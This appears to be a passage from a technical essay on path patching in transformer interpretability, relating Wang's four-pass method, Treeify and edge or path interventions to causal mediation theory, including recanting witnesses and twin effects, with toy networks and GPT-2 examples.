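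The issue does not arise in some small models. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer, with two heads per layer and no MLPs or layer normalisation, to track which symbols it had been instructed to store. With the layer 0 heads as senders and the layer 1 heads as receivers, each link is a single edge. When they changed one "store" instruction to "ignore" and patched only the keys for that item, attention moved away from the item in every case.

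In a larger model, freezing the MLPs can change the measured effect a lot. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studies how language models refuse harmful requests. The experimenters replaced the attention outputs in chosen layers with those from a matched prompt and measured the change in the model's tendency to refuse. Repeating the patch with the original MLP outputs restored in chosen later layers removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the effect. This procedure differs slightly from Wang's because the other heads were free to respond, but the result suggests that a "direct" effect can travel largely through MLPs.

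Wang and colleagues also recompute layer normalisation, so the measured effect includes any rescaling of the receiver's other inputs. The logit lens, a common shortcut for measuring direct effects, skips the final normalisation and multiplies a component's output by the matrix that produces the logits. In the greater-than study, the logit lens and path patching gave nearly identical patterns for neurons in MLP 10, though the magnitudes differed.

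### Giving every path its own input

Wang's procedure handles one link at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise it to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and skip connections:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The sum $f_0(x) + x$ appears twice, because both $f_1$ and the output read it. In the ordinary graph it is a single node, so changing it for one reader changes it for the other. An operation called Treeify removes the sharing. It finds a node with more than one reader, copies that node and everything upstream of it so that each reader has its own copy, and repeats until no node has more than one reader. The order of copying makes no difference. Here the first step gives the output and $f_1$ separate copies of the sum, and the second gives each of the four remaining routes its own copy of $x$:

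$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Each slot now belongs to exactly one path. If all four slots hold the same input, $G_T$ equals $G$.

To see the slots at work, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$. Switching one slot at a time to 0 gives:

| Slot | Path | Output | Drop |
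|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | $x \to Y$ | 11 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | $x \to f_0 \to Y$ | 10 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | $x \to f_1 \to Y$ | 7 | 5 |
| $x_3$ | $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to Y$ | 4 | 8 |

The four-pass procedure also gives the last row, with $f_0$ as the sender and $f_1$ as the receiver. Passes 1 and 2 show that $f_0$ outputs 0 on the corrupted input and 2 on the clean one. In pass 3, the input to $f_1$ is $0 + 1 = 1$. Pass 4 sets the input to $f_1$ to this value and keeps everything else clean, so the output is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. Noising $f_0$ as a whole would instead switch $x_1$ and $x_3$ together and give an output of 2.

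A program doesn't have to build the tree. It can work backwards from the output and stop as soon as the answer is already in storage:

```
value(node, route):      # route = the edges from node to the output
    if all paths through node that finish along route
       carry the same input:
        return node's stored value on that input
    return node.function( value(p, edge from p to node + route)
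                          for each p that node reads )
```

Calling this function on the output node with an empty route returns $G_T$. For slot $x_3$ in the example, the program looks up $f_0(1) = 2$ where the output uses $f_0$ directly, because every path on that branch is clean. It goes further back only on the branch through $f_1$.

This saves a lot of computation when the switched paths form a simple pattern. In the worst case, every component needs a different value for each route out of it, and the computation grows exponentially with depth. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call such experiments "often intractable" and leave them out of their comparison of methods.

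### The match with Pearl's definition

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues begin with a hypothesis that only certain paths are important for a behaviour. Those paths carry a reference input $x_r$, and the others carry a counterfactual input $x_c$. The resulting output is $G_H(x_r, x_c)$, which they identify with Pearl's path-specific effect.

Pearl's modified model and the tree give the same result, which we can check edge by edge. In the modified model, an edge outside the effect subgraph carries the value its source had on the reference input. This corresponds to a branch of the tree whose slots all hold the reference input. An edge inside the subgraph carries a value the model recomputes, so we repeat the check on the edges into its source. A slot therefore receives the new input only if every edge on its path is in the subgraph.

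However, the terminology is reversed. The paths Pearl selects are the ones that switch, which are the unimportant paths in the hypothesis.

| Role | Pearl | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | Reference value | $x_r$ | Clean prompt |
| Input that replaces it | New value | $x_c$ | Corrupted prompt |
| Paths that switch | Selected | Unimportant | |
| Paths that don't switch | Unselected | Important | |

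The clean prompt is usually the reference, in which case $x$ and $x'$ are swapped in the earlier formula for $SE_g$. $G_H$ is an output, whereas Pearl's effect is the difference $G_H(x_r, x_c) - G(x_r)$, which the hypothesis predicts is close to zero.

The match holds for any set of paths that an effect subgraph can select. Treeify can also select sets that no subgraph can, such as the pair of paths in the earlier three-mediator example.

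### Switching one path or all the others

Wang and colleagues switch a candidate path, leave the rest of the model clean, and check whether the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues switch every path they believe to be unimportant and measure the average discrepancy between the two outputs, which should be near zero if they are right. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar division between exploratory patching, which usually tests components one at a time, and confirmatory patching, which tests a whole proposed circuit.

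The greater-than study used path patching both to find a circuit and to test it. Its corrupted sentences replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. The study first patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, and found the largest changes for MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. Further path patching traced what those MLPs depended on. To test the resulting circuit, the study gave corrupted input to every path outside it. The score was the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of all other years, and the patched model kept 89.5% of its original score. When the circuit received the corrupted input instead, the score fell from 81.7% to −36.6%.

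Null results for single paths can't replace the second kind of test. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components that can each produce the behaviour alone. Noising either one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would miss both. Noising both together breaks the behaviour.

The number of paths involved also depends on whether the background run is clean or corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. In a denoising experiment, which starts from a corrupted run, restoring the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then passes its restored output to the neuron. These paths are only a cross-section of the circuit. In a noising experiment, which starts from a clean run and noises everything except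 the chosen paths, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean, so the experiment needs the whole circuit.

### One corrupted input for every path

An experimenter who patches many paths at once could give each path its own corrupted prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same corrupted prompt for all of them, partly because the result then doesn't depend on how finely we divide the graph into nodes. Suppose an attention layer is unimportant, and we rewrite it as a sum of heads. If every head receives the same corrupted prompt, their outputs add up to the layer's output on that prompt. But if the heads receive different prompts, the sum may not match any output the layer would produce, so splitting an unimportant node could make it look important.

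Additive ensembles raise a similar problem. Suppose three heads each copy a name, and a later component reads their average. If all three heads are patched from the same corrupted prompt, they might all copy "Susan", and the later component reads a normal signal for "Susan". If each head is patched from a different prompt, the component reads a blend of three names, which may be unlike any input it received in training. The output might then change because the input is unusual, not because the paths matter.

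Sharing the prompt also saves computation. In the two-layer example, suppose that only the path from $x$ straight to $f_1$ is important. The test then computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_c) + x_c,$$

and the program needs $f_0(x_c)$ only once. Causal scrubbing, a more general test from 2022, usually draws more distinct inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler and cheaper special case.

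However, reusing the same corrupted input hides paths that cancel. Suppose the output is $x + f_0(x)$ and $f_0(x) = -x$, so the output is always 0. Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 5. Switching only the direct path gives $5 - 1 = 4$, and switching only the path through $f_0$ gives $1 - 5 = -4$. Switching both with the same corrupted input gives 0, so both paths appear unimportant. With different corrupted inputs, say 5 for the direct path and 3 for the path through $f_0$, the output would be $5 - 3 = 2$, and the test would detect their effect.

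Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count this as an advantage. A layer may learn to erase information that is useless for the behaviour, and an explanation of the behaviour can leave out both the information and its erasure. That is reasonable if the claim covers only the prompts in the dataset, but the cancellation may fail on other prompts. A joint test does not reveal this possibility, but also switching the two paths separately would.

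### The cost in forward passes

Patching from one sender to one set of receivers takes four passes per pair of prompts. Experiments on the same pair can share passes 1 and 2. Those with the same sender can also share pass 3, because all the other heads are frozen whichever receiver we read. Only pass 4 depends on both the sender and the receivers. It can start at the earliest receiver's layer, since everything before that layer is the same as in pass 2.

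Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against the logits therefore takes 146 passes per pair of prompts, plus a trivial readout for each head. With 200 pairs, that is about 29,000 passes, which can run in large batches. Testing every link between heads takes far more passes. There are 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 links when queries, keys and values count separately, and each link needs its own pass 4. With 200 pairs of prompts, that is about 5.7 million passes. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives patching between each pair of heads as an example where the compute required soon becomes impractical. *APP* (2025) automates a narrower search, which tests all the heads in earlier layers as senders for one receiver and then treats the strongest as new receivers.

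If MLPs count as separate nodes, pass 3 is unnecessary. *How To Do Patching Fast* explains that a receiver's input is a sum, so a program can replace the sender's current output with its corrupted one in that input by subtracting the first and adding the second. This shortcut fails under Wang's convention because the change must also pass through the MLPs between sender and receiver, and subtraction can't compute their new outputs.

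### Common mistakes

It is easy to freeze the wrong parts of the model when implementing path patching. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a four-pass recipe that freezes every downstream component except the receivers. But its experiments on GPT-2 medium follow Wang and colleagues and recompute the MLPs. Someone who followed the recipe literally would freeze the MLPs and could get different results.

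The direction of the patch is also easy to get wrong. That paper labels its two prompts A and B, runs the model on B and inserts activations from A. Wang and colleagues run the model on the original prompt and insert activations from the new one. A reader who assumes the model always runs on the first prompt will swap noising and denoising.

Most receivers belong to heads that pass 3 freezes. In that pass, the program has to record the query, key or value that the head would compute, even though the head's frozen output then overrides it. If the program records the stored clean activation instead, every effect is exactly zero. If it replaces the head's whole output in pass 4, it can't separate the effects of queries, keys and values.

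When several receivers are in different layers, Wang's algorithm fixes all their inputs at the values from pass 3. For example, if the receivers are the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0, the change in 9.9's output can't alter 10.0's query in pass 4, because pass 3 recorded that query with 9.9 frozen. Code that recomputes 10.0's query in pass 4 would also include the effect of 9.9's changed output on that query.

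The two prompts must also line up token by token. Wang and colleagues use only names, places and objects that are one token long. If a name in the corrupted prompt took two tokens, every later token would shift by one position, and the patch would insert activations from a different word.

Unlike GPT-2, many newer models use grouped-query attention, which complicates patching because several heads share one set of keys and values. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that replacing the weights that produce these keys and values affects the whole group, and the same is true of replacing the shared keys themselves. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models in which four heads share each set, avoids this by recomputing one head's attention scores with the other input's keys, while the other three heads still use the original keys. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent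 Symbolic Circuit* (2026) instead patches each head's own output. This also doesn't change the other heads in the group, but it doesn't separate the key, query and value routes into the head.

Two quick tests catch many of these errors. When the clean prompt is used for both inputs, the patched run should reproduce the clean logits up to rounding. When every path is switched to the corrupted input, the run should reproduce the corrupted logits. Neither test shows that a measured effect is specific to the chosen heads, so the in-context learning experiments add two controls. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The other patches the chosen heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains unrelated tokens, so any remaining effect must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

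## The recanting witness problem and what it means in a network

When an experimenter patches the path from head 3.0 to head 8.6, head 8.6 receives head 3.0's corrupted output while the rest of the model receives its clean output. Avin and colleagues call a variable that takes two values in this way a recanting witness, after a witness who tells one story and later changes it. They prove that researchers who study people can't measure an effect that depends on such a variable, however many experiments they run. Path patching routinely measures these effects, because an experimenter can run a network on both inputs and keep both results.

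### The criterion

Avin and colleagues imagine an investigator who knows the causal graph and can run every possible experiment. Each experiment sets some variables to chosen values and records how often the others take each of their values. The investigator doesn't know the functions inside the graph and can't see the hidden factors that make individuals respond differently. An effect is identifiable if the results of all these experiments determine it uniquely.

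Take an effect subgraph $g$, the set of edges that carry the new input. A variable $R$, other than the input itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of these paths:

- a path from the input to $R$ inside $g$
- a path from $R$ to the outcome inside $g$
- a path from $R$ to the outcome that uses at least one edge outside $g$

If any variable meets this criterion, the effect along $g$ is not identifiable. If none does, it is identifiable in models without hidden common causes.

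In the AZT example, pneumonia is a recanting witness for the question about antibiotics. Survival has to respond to the pneumonia a patient would have on AZT, while the antibiotics respond to the pneumonia the same patient would have without it. The matching question about painkillers has no witness, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Two experiments answer it. One measures how common headaches are without AZT, and the other measures survival on AZT with headaches set to each level $h$:

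$$P(S = s) = \sum_h P\big(S(1,h) = s\big)\, P\big(H(0) = h\big).$$

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The proof uses two very small models. A binary input $Z$ affects a binary variable $R$, and each individual has one of three equally common hidden types.

| Hidden type | Model 1, $Z=0$ | Model 1, $Z=1$ | Model 2, $Z=0$ | Model 2, $Z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R=0$ | $R=1$ | $R=1$ | $R=1$ |
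| 2 | $R=1$ | $R=0$ | $R=1$ | $R=0$ |
| 3 | $R=1$ | $R=0$ | $R=0$ | $R=0$ |

The two models predict the same result for every experiment. In both, setting $Z$ to 0 gives $R=1$ in two thirds of individuals, and setting $Z$ to 1 gives $R=1$ in one third. Setting $R$ directly doesn't distinguish the models either, because nothing else depends on $R$ yet.

They disagree about how the two results line up within individuals. Write $R(0)$ and $R(1)$ for the values of $R$ that the same individual would have under each input. In Model 1, type 1 has $R(0)=0$ and $R(1)=1$, so this combination has probability 1/3. In Model 2 no type has it, so its probability is 0. To tell the models apart, the investigator would have to see both values for one individual, but each experiment gives only one. (Treating the same person twice doesn't solve this, since the person may have changed in between.)

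To turn this into a path-specific effect, we add a variable $V$ that copies $R$, and an outcome $Y$ that equals 1 if $R$, $V$ or a fair coin equals 1. We want the effect of switching $Z$ from 0 to 1 only along $Z \to R \to V \to Y$, so $Y$ receives $R(0)$ through the direct edge from $R$ and $R(1)$ through $V$. $Y$ is therefore 0 only if $R(0)$, $R(1)$ and the coin are all 0.

In Model 1, no type has $R=0$ under both inputs, so $Y$ is always 1. In Model 2, type 3 has $R=0$ under both inputs, so $Y$ is 0 with probability $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$. When $Z$ is 0 along every path, $Y$ is 1 with probability $5/6$ in both models. The effect along the path is therefore $1 - 5/6 = 1/6$ in Model 1 and $5/6 - 5/6 = 0$ in Model 2.

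The general formula shows where the missing information enters:

$$P(Y=y) = \sum_{r,\,r',\,v} P\big(Y(r,v)=y\big)\; P\big(V(r')=v\big)\; P\big(R(0)=r,\; R(1)=r'\big).$$

Experiments supply the first two factors but not the last, the joint distribution of the witness's two values. Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, traces the failure of natural direct and indirect effects to the same factor, which arises whenever the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

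Extra assumptions can let us determine the effect. If we assume that switching $Z$ to 1 never raises $R$, only Model 2 remains possible and the effect is 0. Without that assumption, we can still use the experiments to bound the effect between 0 and 1/6, the values given by the two models. Avin and colleagues note that linear models also avoid the problem, since a path's effect then doesn't depend on how the witness's values under the two settings of $Z$ are paired.

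### Moving the blocked edges back to the input

Avin and colleagues also prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only edges leaving the input. The proof uses two rules for rewriting the set of blocked edges. The first, described earlier, moves the blocks from all the edges out of a variable to all the edges into it. The second lets us unblock an edge if every path to it from the input already crosses another blocked edge, because no change can reach it.

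We apply the rules until neither changes anything. When there is no witness, all the remaining blocks are on edges that leave the input. For the painkiller question, the block moves back to AZT → headaches. For the antibiotics question, it stops at pneumonia → antibiotics because pneumonia's edge to survival is open.

An effect defined by blocking only the input's outgoing edges is identifiable because every other variable then takes a single value. The input may send different values along different edges, but the investigator chooses them, so there is no unknown joint distribution. If the hidden factors are independent, the probability of the outcome splits into terms that ordinary experiments can estimate. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) calls such changes edge interventions and treats them as the special case of path-specific effects that is always identifiable under this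 assumption.

That independence is a strong assumption. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that even with one mediator and no witness, a natural effect depends on how a person's mediator under one treatment relates to that person's response under the other. For example, the people whose mediator changes most may be those for whom it matters least. No study design can check this relationship, because nobody is ever in both conditions. Researchers who report natural effects from a randomised trial have therefore assumed something the trial could not test.

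### Which heads have a witness

The natural indirect effect through one head of GPT-2 small switches every path through that head and no others. We can use the component graph, in which each component receives each earlier component's output separately, and treat the embedding as the input.

A head in layer 0 reads only the embedding, so no component lies between it and the input. Later components receive its changed output and pass on the result along all their edges. We get the effect by blocking every edge out of the input except the one into this head. This setup has no recanting witness and takes the form that Avin and colleagues' result requires.

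Every head after layer 0 has at least one recanting witness. Head 9.9, for example, reads the output of head 8.6, which also reaches the logits without passing through 9.9. The indirect effect through 9.9 requires 8.6 to send its new output to 9.9 and its old output everywhere else. All 117 components in layers 0 to 8 are witnesses for 9.9 in the same way. The 12 heads in layer 0 are also witnesses for that layer's MLP. Those heads are the only ones of the model's 156 components that have no witness. In a transformer that computes a layer's heads and MLP in parallel, the first MLP would have none either.

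If the states of the residual stream are nodes, the same 12 heads have no recanting witness, but the paths fork at a different place. For head 9.9, they fork at the state entering layer 9, which has one edge into each of the layer's heads and another that bypasses them. Earlier components still meet the criterion because they reach the output by both routes, but the experiment needs two values of this state only. Everything from layer 9 onwards depends on the prompt only through this state, so an experimenter could treat it as the input. Head 9.9 would then be a first-layer head of a shorter network, with no witness. Whether a witness exists, like which paths exist, depends on the graph and where it begins.

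Switching all of head 0.1's paths together creates no recanting witness, but isolating a single link can. Path patching from 0.1 to 8.6 makes 0.1 a witness, because 8.6 must get the new value of 0.1 while the other readers of 0.1 get the old one. When ordered mediators each affect all the later ones, the only single paths that avoid the problem are the direct path and the path through the last mediator alone. These are the same two that remain separable under Zhou's rule of one input per mediator.

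### Why the witness doesn't stop path patching

In Avin and colleagues' setting, an investigator has to infer unknown functions from frequencies. A network's code and weights specify its functions, and the same prompt produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding. A pair of prompts corresponds to an individual, and the experimenter can run the model on both.

If Models 1 and 2 were programs, we could evaluate $R$ six times, once for each hidden type under each input, to fill in the whole table and see which model we had. The stored runs would give us the joint distribution, which we can't get from any trial.

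*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) applies path patching to a transformer that scores how well a document matches a search query, using pairs of inputs that differ in only one property, such as whether a search term appears. The procedure keeps the senders' original activations for every route except the patched one, so it has both values of each witness.

The resulting effect is exact for each pair of prompts and needs no assumption about independent hidden factors. But an average over many pairs depends on how the experimenter matched the prompts. If each clean prompt could have several corrupted partners, two pairings of the same prompts can give different averages, just as the two small models pair the same values of $R$ differently. The experimenter at least knows the pairing and can report it.

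### Identification and interpretation are separate problems

According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator, because skip connections carry information from earlier components around whatever the experimenter patches. This is slightly too strong, because although every component has a bypass, no intermediate variable feeds both a first-layer head and its bypass. The problem also doesn't arise when the mediator is the whole residual stream at one layer, since nothing goes around it.

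A recanting witness prevents ordinary experiments from determining a path-specific effect, but activation patching is not an ordinary experiment. The guaranteed witness therefore doesn't justify their suspicion that patching fails to isolate what a component contributes, though the suspicion may be justified on other grounds. Patching results are hard to interpret because of interaction, the dependence of one component's effect on the state of the others, which their paper goes on to measure.

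Either problem can occur without the other. In the toy residual network from earlier, $m_1$ reads only the input, so the indirect effect through it has no witness. Yet that effect is 1 when the rest of the network runs on input 0, and 8 when it runs on input 1. If we remove the threshold and the square, the network becomes linear. In this linear network, $m_1$ is a witness for the indirect effect through $m_2$, but that effect is 2 in either background. So we can't tell how much a network's effects depend on the background by searching its graph for witnesses.

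### States that no prompt produces

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and the mixture may never occur on any real input. So even an effect we can compute exactly may not reflect how the model ordinarily behaves.

The toy network makes this concrete. Component $m_2$ reads the sum $x + m_1$, which is 0 when the input is 0 and 2 when the input is 1. To isolate the path through $m_1$ and then $m_2$, we have to give $m_2$ a sum of 1, which neither input produces. The original component subtracts 1 from the sum and outputs 0. Now suppose a different $m_2$ simply halves the sum. If 0 and 1 are the only inputs, both versions have identical activations in every ordinary run, but they differ in the patched one:

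| | Original $m_2$ | Halving $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output when the sum is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output when the sum is 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output when the sum is 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Path effect, all-0 background | 0 | 0.25 |
| Path effect, all-1 background | 5 | 2.75 |

The path effect is a legitimate causal fact about how $m_2$ would respond to a value it never receives in use, and patching measures it correctly. But two networks can have different path effects even if their corresponding components behave identically on every real input.

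Something similar can happen in the indirect object task. If we patch only one of the two duplicate token heads, the residual stream at the second "John" combines one head's output for a repeated name with the other's output for a new name. Some combinations like this may never arise from any sentence, and training did not specifically prepare the later heads to handle them sensibly. A large effect could then be an artifact of the unusual input. The risk is smaller when the two prompts are similar, because the mixture can't be very far from either real state. It is also smaller if the later component receives a wide range of mixtures on ordinary text.

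### When randomness brings the problem back

The argument that a network has no hidden types assumes that the network is deterministic. Some experiments corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings instead of changing its words. If the code draws new noise in every pass, a component such as head 3.0 no longer has a single corrupted output.

Suppose the output is $y = (a-b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are copies of the same activation that arrive by different routes, and noise gives the activation a variance of 1. In any real run the copies are equal, so $y$ is 0. If the experimenter computes them in separate passes with fresh noise, $y$ averages 2, and the paths appear to have an effect that comes entirely from the mismatched noise. Reusing the same noise in every pass prevents this.

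The same issue arises in statistics. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) gives an expression for one path effect that contains the same mediator twice, under the same treatment both times. The paper warns that both copies stand for one realised value in one person. Replacing them with independent draws would lose the dependence between them.

Sampled text is a harder case. When a language model reasons in writing, it samples each token from its predicted probabilities, and each sampled token becomes input to later steps. An early step can affect the answer both directly and through a later step, so it can be a witness. Suppose the early step is "yes" with probability 2/3 on one prompt and 1/3 on the other. These are the frequencies of $R=1$ in the two small models, and which model applies depends on the sampling program.

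Suppose the program draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. One version writes "yes" on the first prompt if $u < 2/3$ and on the second if $u < 1/3$. If both runs use the same $u$, this version reproduces Model 2. Another version keeps the rule for the first prompt but writes "yes" on the second if $u > 2/3$. The probability of "yes" on the second prompt is still 1/3, but this version reproduces Model 1. The network's weights and probabilities are the same in both versions, but the path effect differs.

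To measure an exact path effect through sampled text, an experimenter therefore has to specify the sampling program and use the same random numbers across runs. Always choosing the most likely token avoids the issue, but the experimenter is then measuring a system that doesn't sample.

### What statisticians estimate instead

Statisticians can't rerun a patient with the same randomness, so they have looked for other quantities that data can determine. One popular approach replaces each person's mediator with a random draw from the mediator's distribution under one of the treatments. This interventional effect is identifiable even when there is a recanting witness. However, *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) proves that it can be non-zero even when the treatment affects no one's outcome through the mediator.

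For example, suppose a drug raises an enzyme from 0 to 1 in half of patients and leaves it at 0 in the others, and the enzyme affects health only in those others. The drug then changes no patient's health through the enzyme. But if we assign each patient an enzyme level drawn at random from the treated distribution, half of the sensitive patients get a level of 1. If that raises their health score by 1, the average effect across all patients is 1/4. The same error can occur in a network when we patch in activations from randomly chosen prompts. A head's activation may differ between the two prompts in some matched pairs but affect the output only in other pairs. Random patching will then show an effect through that head that is absent from every matched pair.

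#### Recanting twins

*Recanting twins* (Vo, Williams and colleagues, 2024) named and developed Díaz's proposal to randomise the witness instead of the mediator. A recanting twin is a random draw from the witness's distribution under one treatment, among people with the same background characteristics. It replaces the witness on one of the two routes, so the calculation never needs the same person's witness values under both treatments. If a path transmits no effect in anyone, its twin effect is zero, but its interventional effect may not be.

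The replacement effect can still differ a lot from the original. We can calculate both for the two small models, extended with $V$ and $Y$ as before. The table gives the change in the probability that $Y=1$ when $Z$ goes from 0 to 1, with the route through $V$ switching before the direct one.

| Route | Natural effect, Model 1 | Natural effect, Model 2 | Twin effect, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
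| $R \to V \to Y$ | 1/6 | 0 | −1/18 |
| $R \to Y$ | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/9 |
| Total | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

The twin effects are the same in both models, as they must be if experiments determine them. But for the route through $V$, the twin effect is negative, while the natural effect is positive in one model and zero in the other.

The twin effects generally add up to the total effect only when a further term is included. This term is zero if the witness lacks any one of its links to the treatment, the mediator or the outcome. Vo and colleagues propose a test for whether the term is zero, and suggest that if the test finds no evidence against this, it may be reasonable to interpret twin effects as natural ones. The small models are a reason for caution, because the term is zero there by coincidence even though $R$ has all three links.

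Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, simulated 320 settings to see how often the two kinds of effect disagree. Across four scenarios, the path rankings differed in 15% to 56% of cases and the signs differed in 5% to 43%. How often they disagreed depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which no experiment can measure. The effects coincide exactly when the outcome is linear in the witness and mediator, with no interaction between them.

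For a fixed pair of prompts in a deterministic network, each component has only one possible value on each prompt. A draw from that distribution always returns that value, so the twin effect equals the natural one and has no advantage over it. The two effects differ only if the experimenter draws the replacement from other prompts. Tests that choose corrupted prompts independently for different routes, as causal scrubbing usually does, are closer to measuring twin effects.

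#### Changing the information instead of the cause

Díaz presents twins as part of a broader idea of intervening on what a variable transmits while leaving the variable alone. His model is the audit study, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. This changes what the employer learns about an applicant's race or gender without changing anyone's race or gender. Path patching similarly changes what the receiver reads while leaving the sender's output intact for every other component.

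However, the measure Díaz builds on this differs from a path-specific effect. It measures how much of the association between treatment and outcome disappears when a random draw replaces the treatment along a path. This describes how strongly a population's outcomes depend on that path, rather than comparing two chosen inputs.

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, stay closer to the original question. They send the new treatment value along the chosen path and let all other edges carry their ordinary values, but they give the variables on the path a fresh, independent copy of the hidden factors. The effect is then identifiable even with a recanting witness, but it no longer describes a single individual. A deterministic network has no hidden factors to copy, so their path intervention gives the same result as path patching.

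#### Splitting the treatment

Another approach supposes that the treatment has separate components, each responsible for certain edges, so there is no need to imagine one person under two treatments. For example, a drug might contain one ingredient that causes pneumonia and another that acts directly on survival. A future trial could then give patients one ingredient without the other. "Separable effects" are the ordinary effects of such treatments, which don't exist yet.

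Vo and colleagues show that when there is a witness and only the treatment is separable, their twin effects still depend on untestable assumptions about one person in two conditions. If the witness is separable too, those assumptions are unnecessary and a randomised trial could in principle measure the effects. For the antibiotics question, pneumonia would have to be split into one part that affects survival and another that leads doctors to prescribe.

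Such a trial is possible for any component of a network, though it is hard to imagine for pneumonia. Treeify produces a fully separated version of the graph. The experimenter can set the copies independently, so the separable effects equal the natural ones.

#### Proxies for what nobody measured

Two methods from 2026 deal with missing measurements. Wu and colleagues allow the witness to be unmeasured if two observed variables carry enough information about it. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of proxies for unmeasured common causes of the treatment, the witness, the mediator and the outcome.

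Bai and colleagues apply their method to prenatal care and premature birth. Good care might reduce early births by preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. It might also lead women to stop smoking, and withdrawal could make preeclampsia worse. Earlier analyses combined these routes and reported that good care *raised* the risk of premature birth through preeclampsia. The new method targets only the route from care to preeclampsia to birth, leaving out any change in smoking.

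Despite the papers' titles, neither method recovers the effect that Avin and colleagues proved unidentifiable. Both choose a path on which the witness keeps the same value, so there is no recanting by the original criterion. In GPT-2, the corresponding effect through head 9.9 would include only what the head receives directly from the embedding. It would leave out all input from the S-inhibition heads, which steer 9.9 away from "John". The proxies are unnecessary in a network whose activations are all available, though they might be useful to someone who can see a model's outputs but not its internal states.

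## Intervening on nodes, edges and whole paths

An experimenter who replaces a component's output can send the new value to every later component, to only some of them, or along only some of the routes beyond them. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) classifies these options as node, edge and path interventions. A node intervention sets a variable to one value for every component that takes it as input. An edge intervention can set a different value for each of those components. A path intervention can set a different value for each route from the variable to the outcome.

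Their example of an edge intervention is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking affects heart disease only through nicotine, switching to these cigarettes removes that effect but leaves smoking's other effects in place.

Node interventions are a special case of edge interventions, in which every edge out of a variable carries the same value. Edge interventions are in turn a special case of path interventions, in which all paths that begin with the same edge carry the same value. (No path in the list may be the beginning of another, because the two could then give conflicting instructions for the same route.)

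In the toy residual network, $m_1$ copies the input, $m_2$ switches on only if $x$ and $m_1$ are both on, and the readout squares the sum of all three. The input has three outgoing edges and four paths to the output. If each edge or path can carry 0 or 1, there are 2 node interventions on the input, 8 edge interventions and 16 path interventions. Eight of the path interventions can't be reproduced by edge interventions, because they send different values along the two paths that begin with $x \to m_1$. With three ordered mediators, the numbers are 2, 16 and 256, and Zhou's rule of one input per mediator allows only the 16 edge interventions.

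### When an edge patch is a node patch

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call an edge intervention node consistent if, for each variable, it sets either all of the outgoing edges or none of them, and gives all the edges it sets from that variable the same value. Edges that can't affect the outcome don't count. A node-consistent edge intervention has the same result as the corresponding node intervention.

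In the toy network, $m_2$ has only one outgoing edge, so patching that edge is the same as noising $m_2$. But $m_1$ has two, and patching only the edge to $m_2$ is not equivalent to any node intervention on $m_1$. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, sending head 3.0's corrupted output to every later component is the same as noising head 3.0, but sending it only to head 8.6 is not. Giving 8.6 the output from one corrupted prompt and all other components the output from another is not equivalent to a node intervention either, because head 3.0's outgoing edges then carry different values.

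The kind of intervention depends on which variable we treat as being set. Patching $m_1 \to m_2$ is an edge intervention on $m_1$ but a path intervention on the input $x$, since $x$ takes its corrupted value along $x \to m_1 \to m_2 \to y$ and its clean value along the other three paths. No edge intervention on $x$ can do this, because the edge $x \to m_1$ would have to carry both values. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call this a failure of edge consistency and treat the recanting witness as a special case of it.

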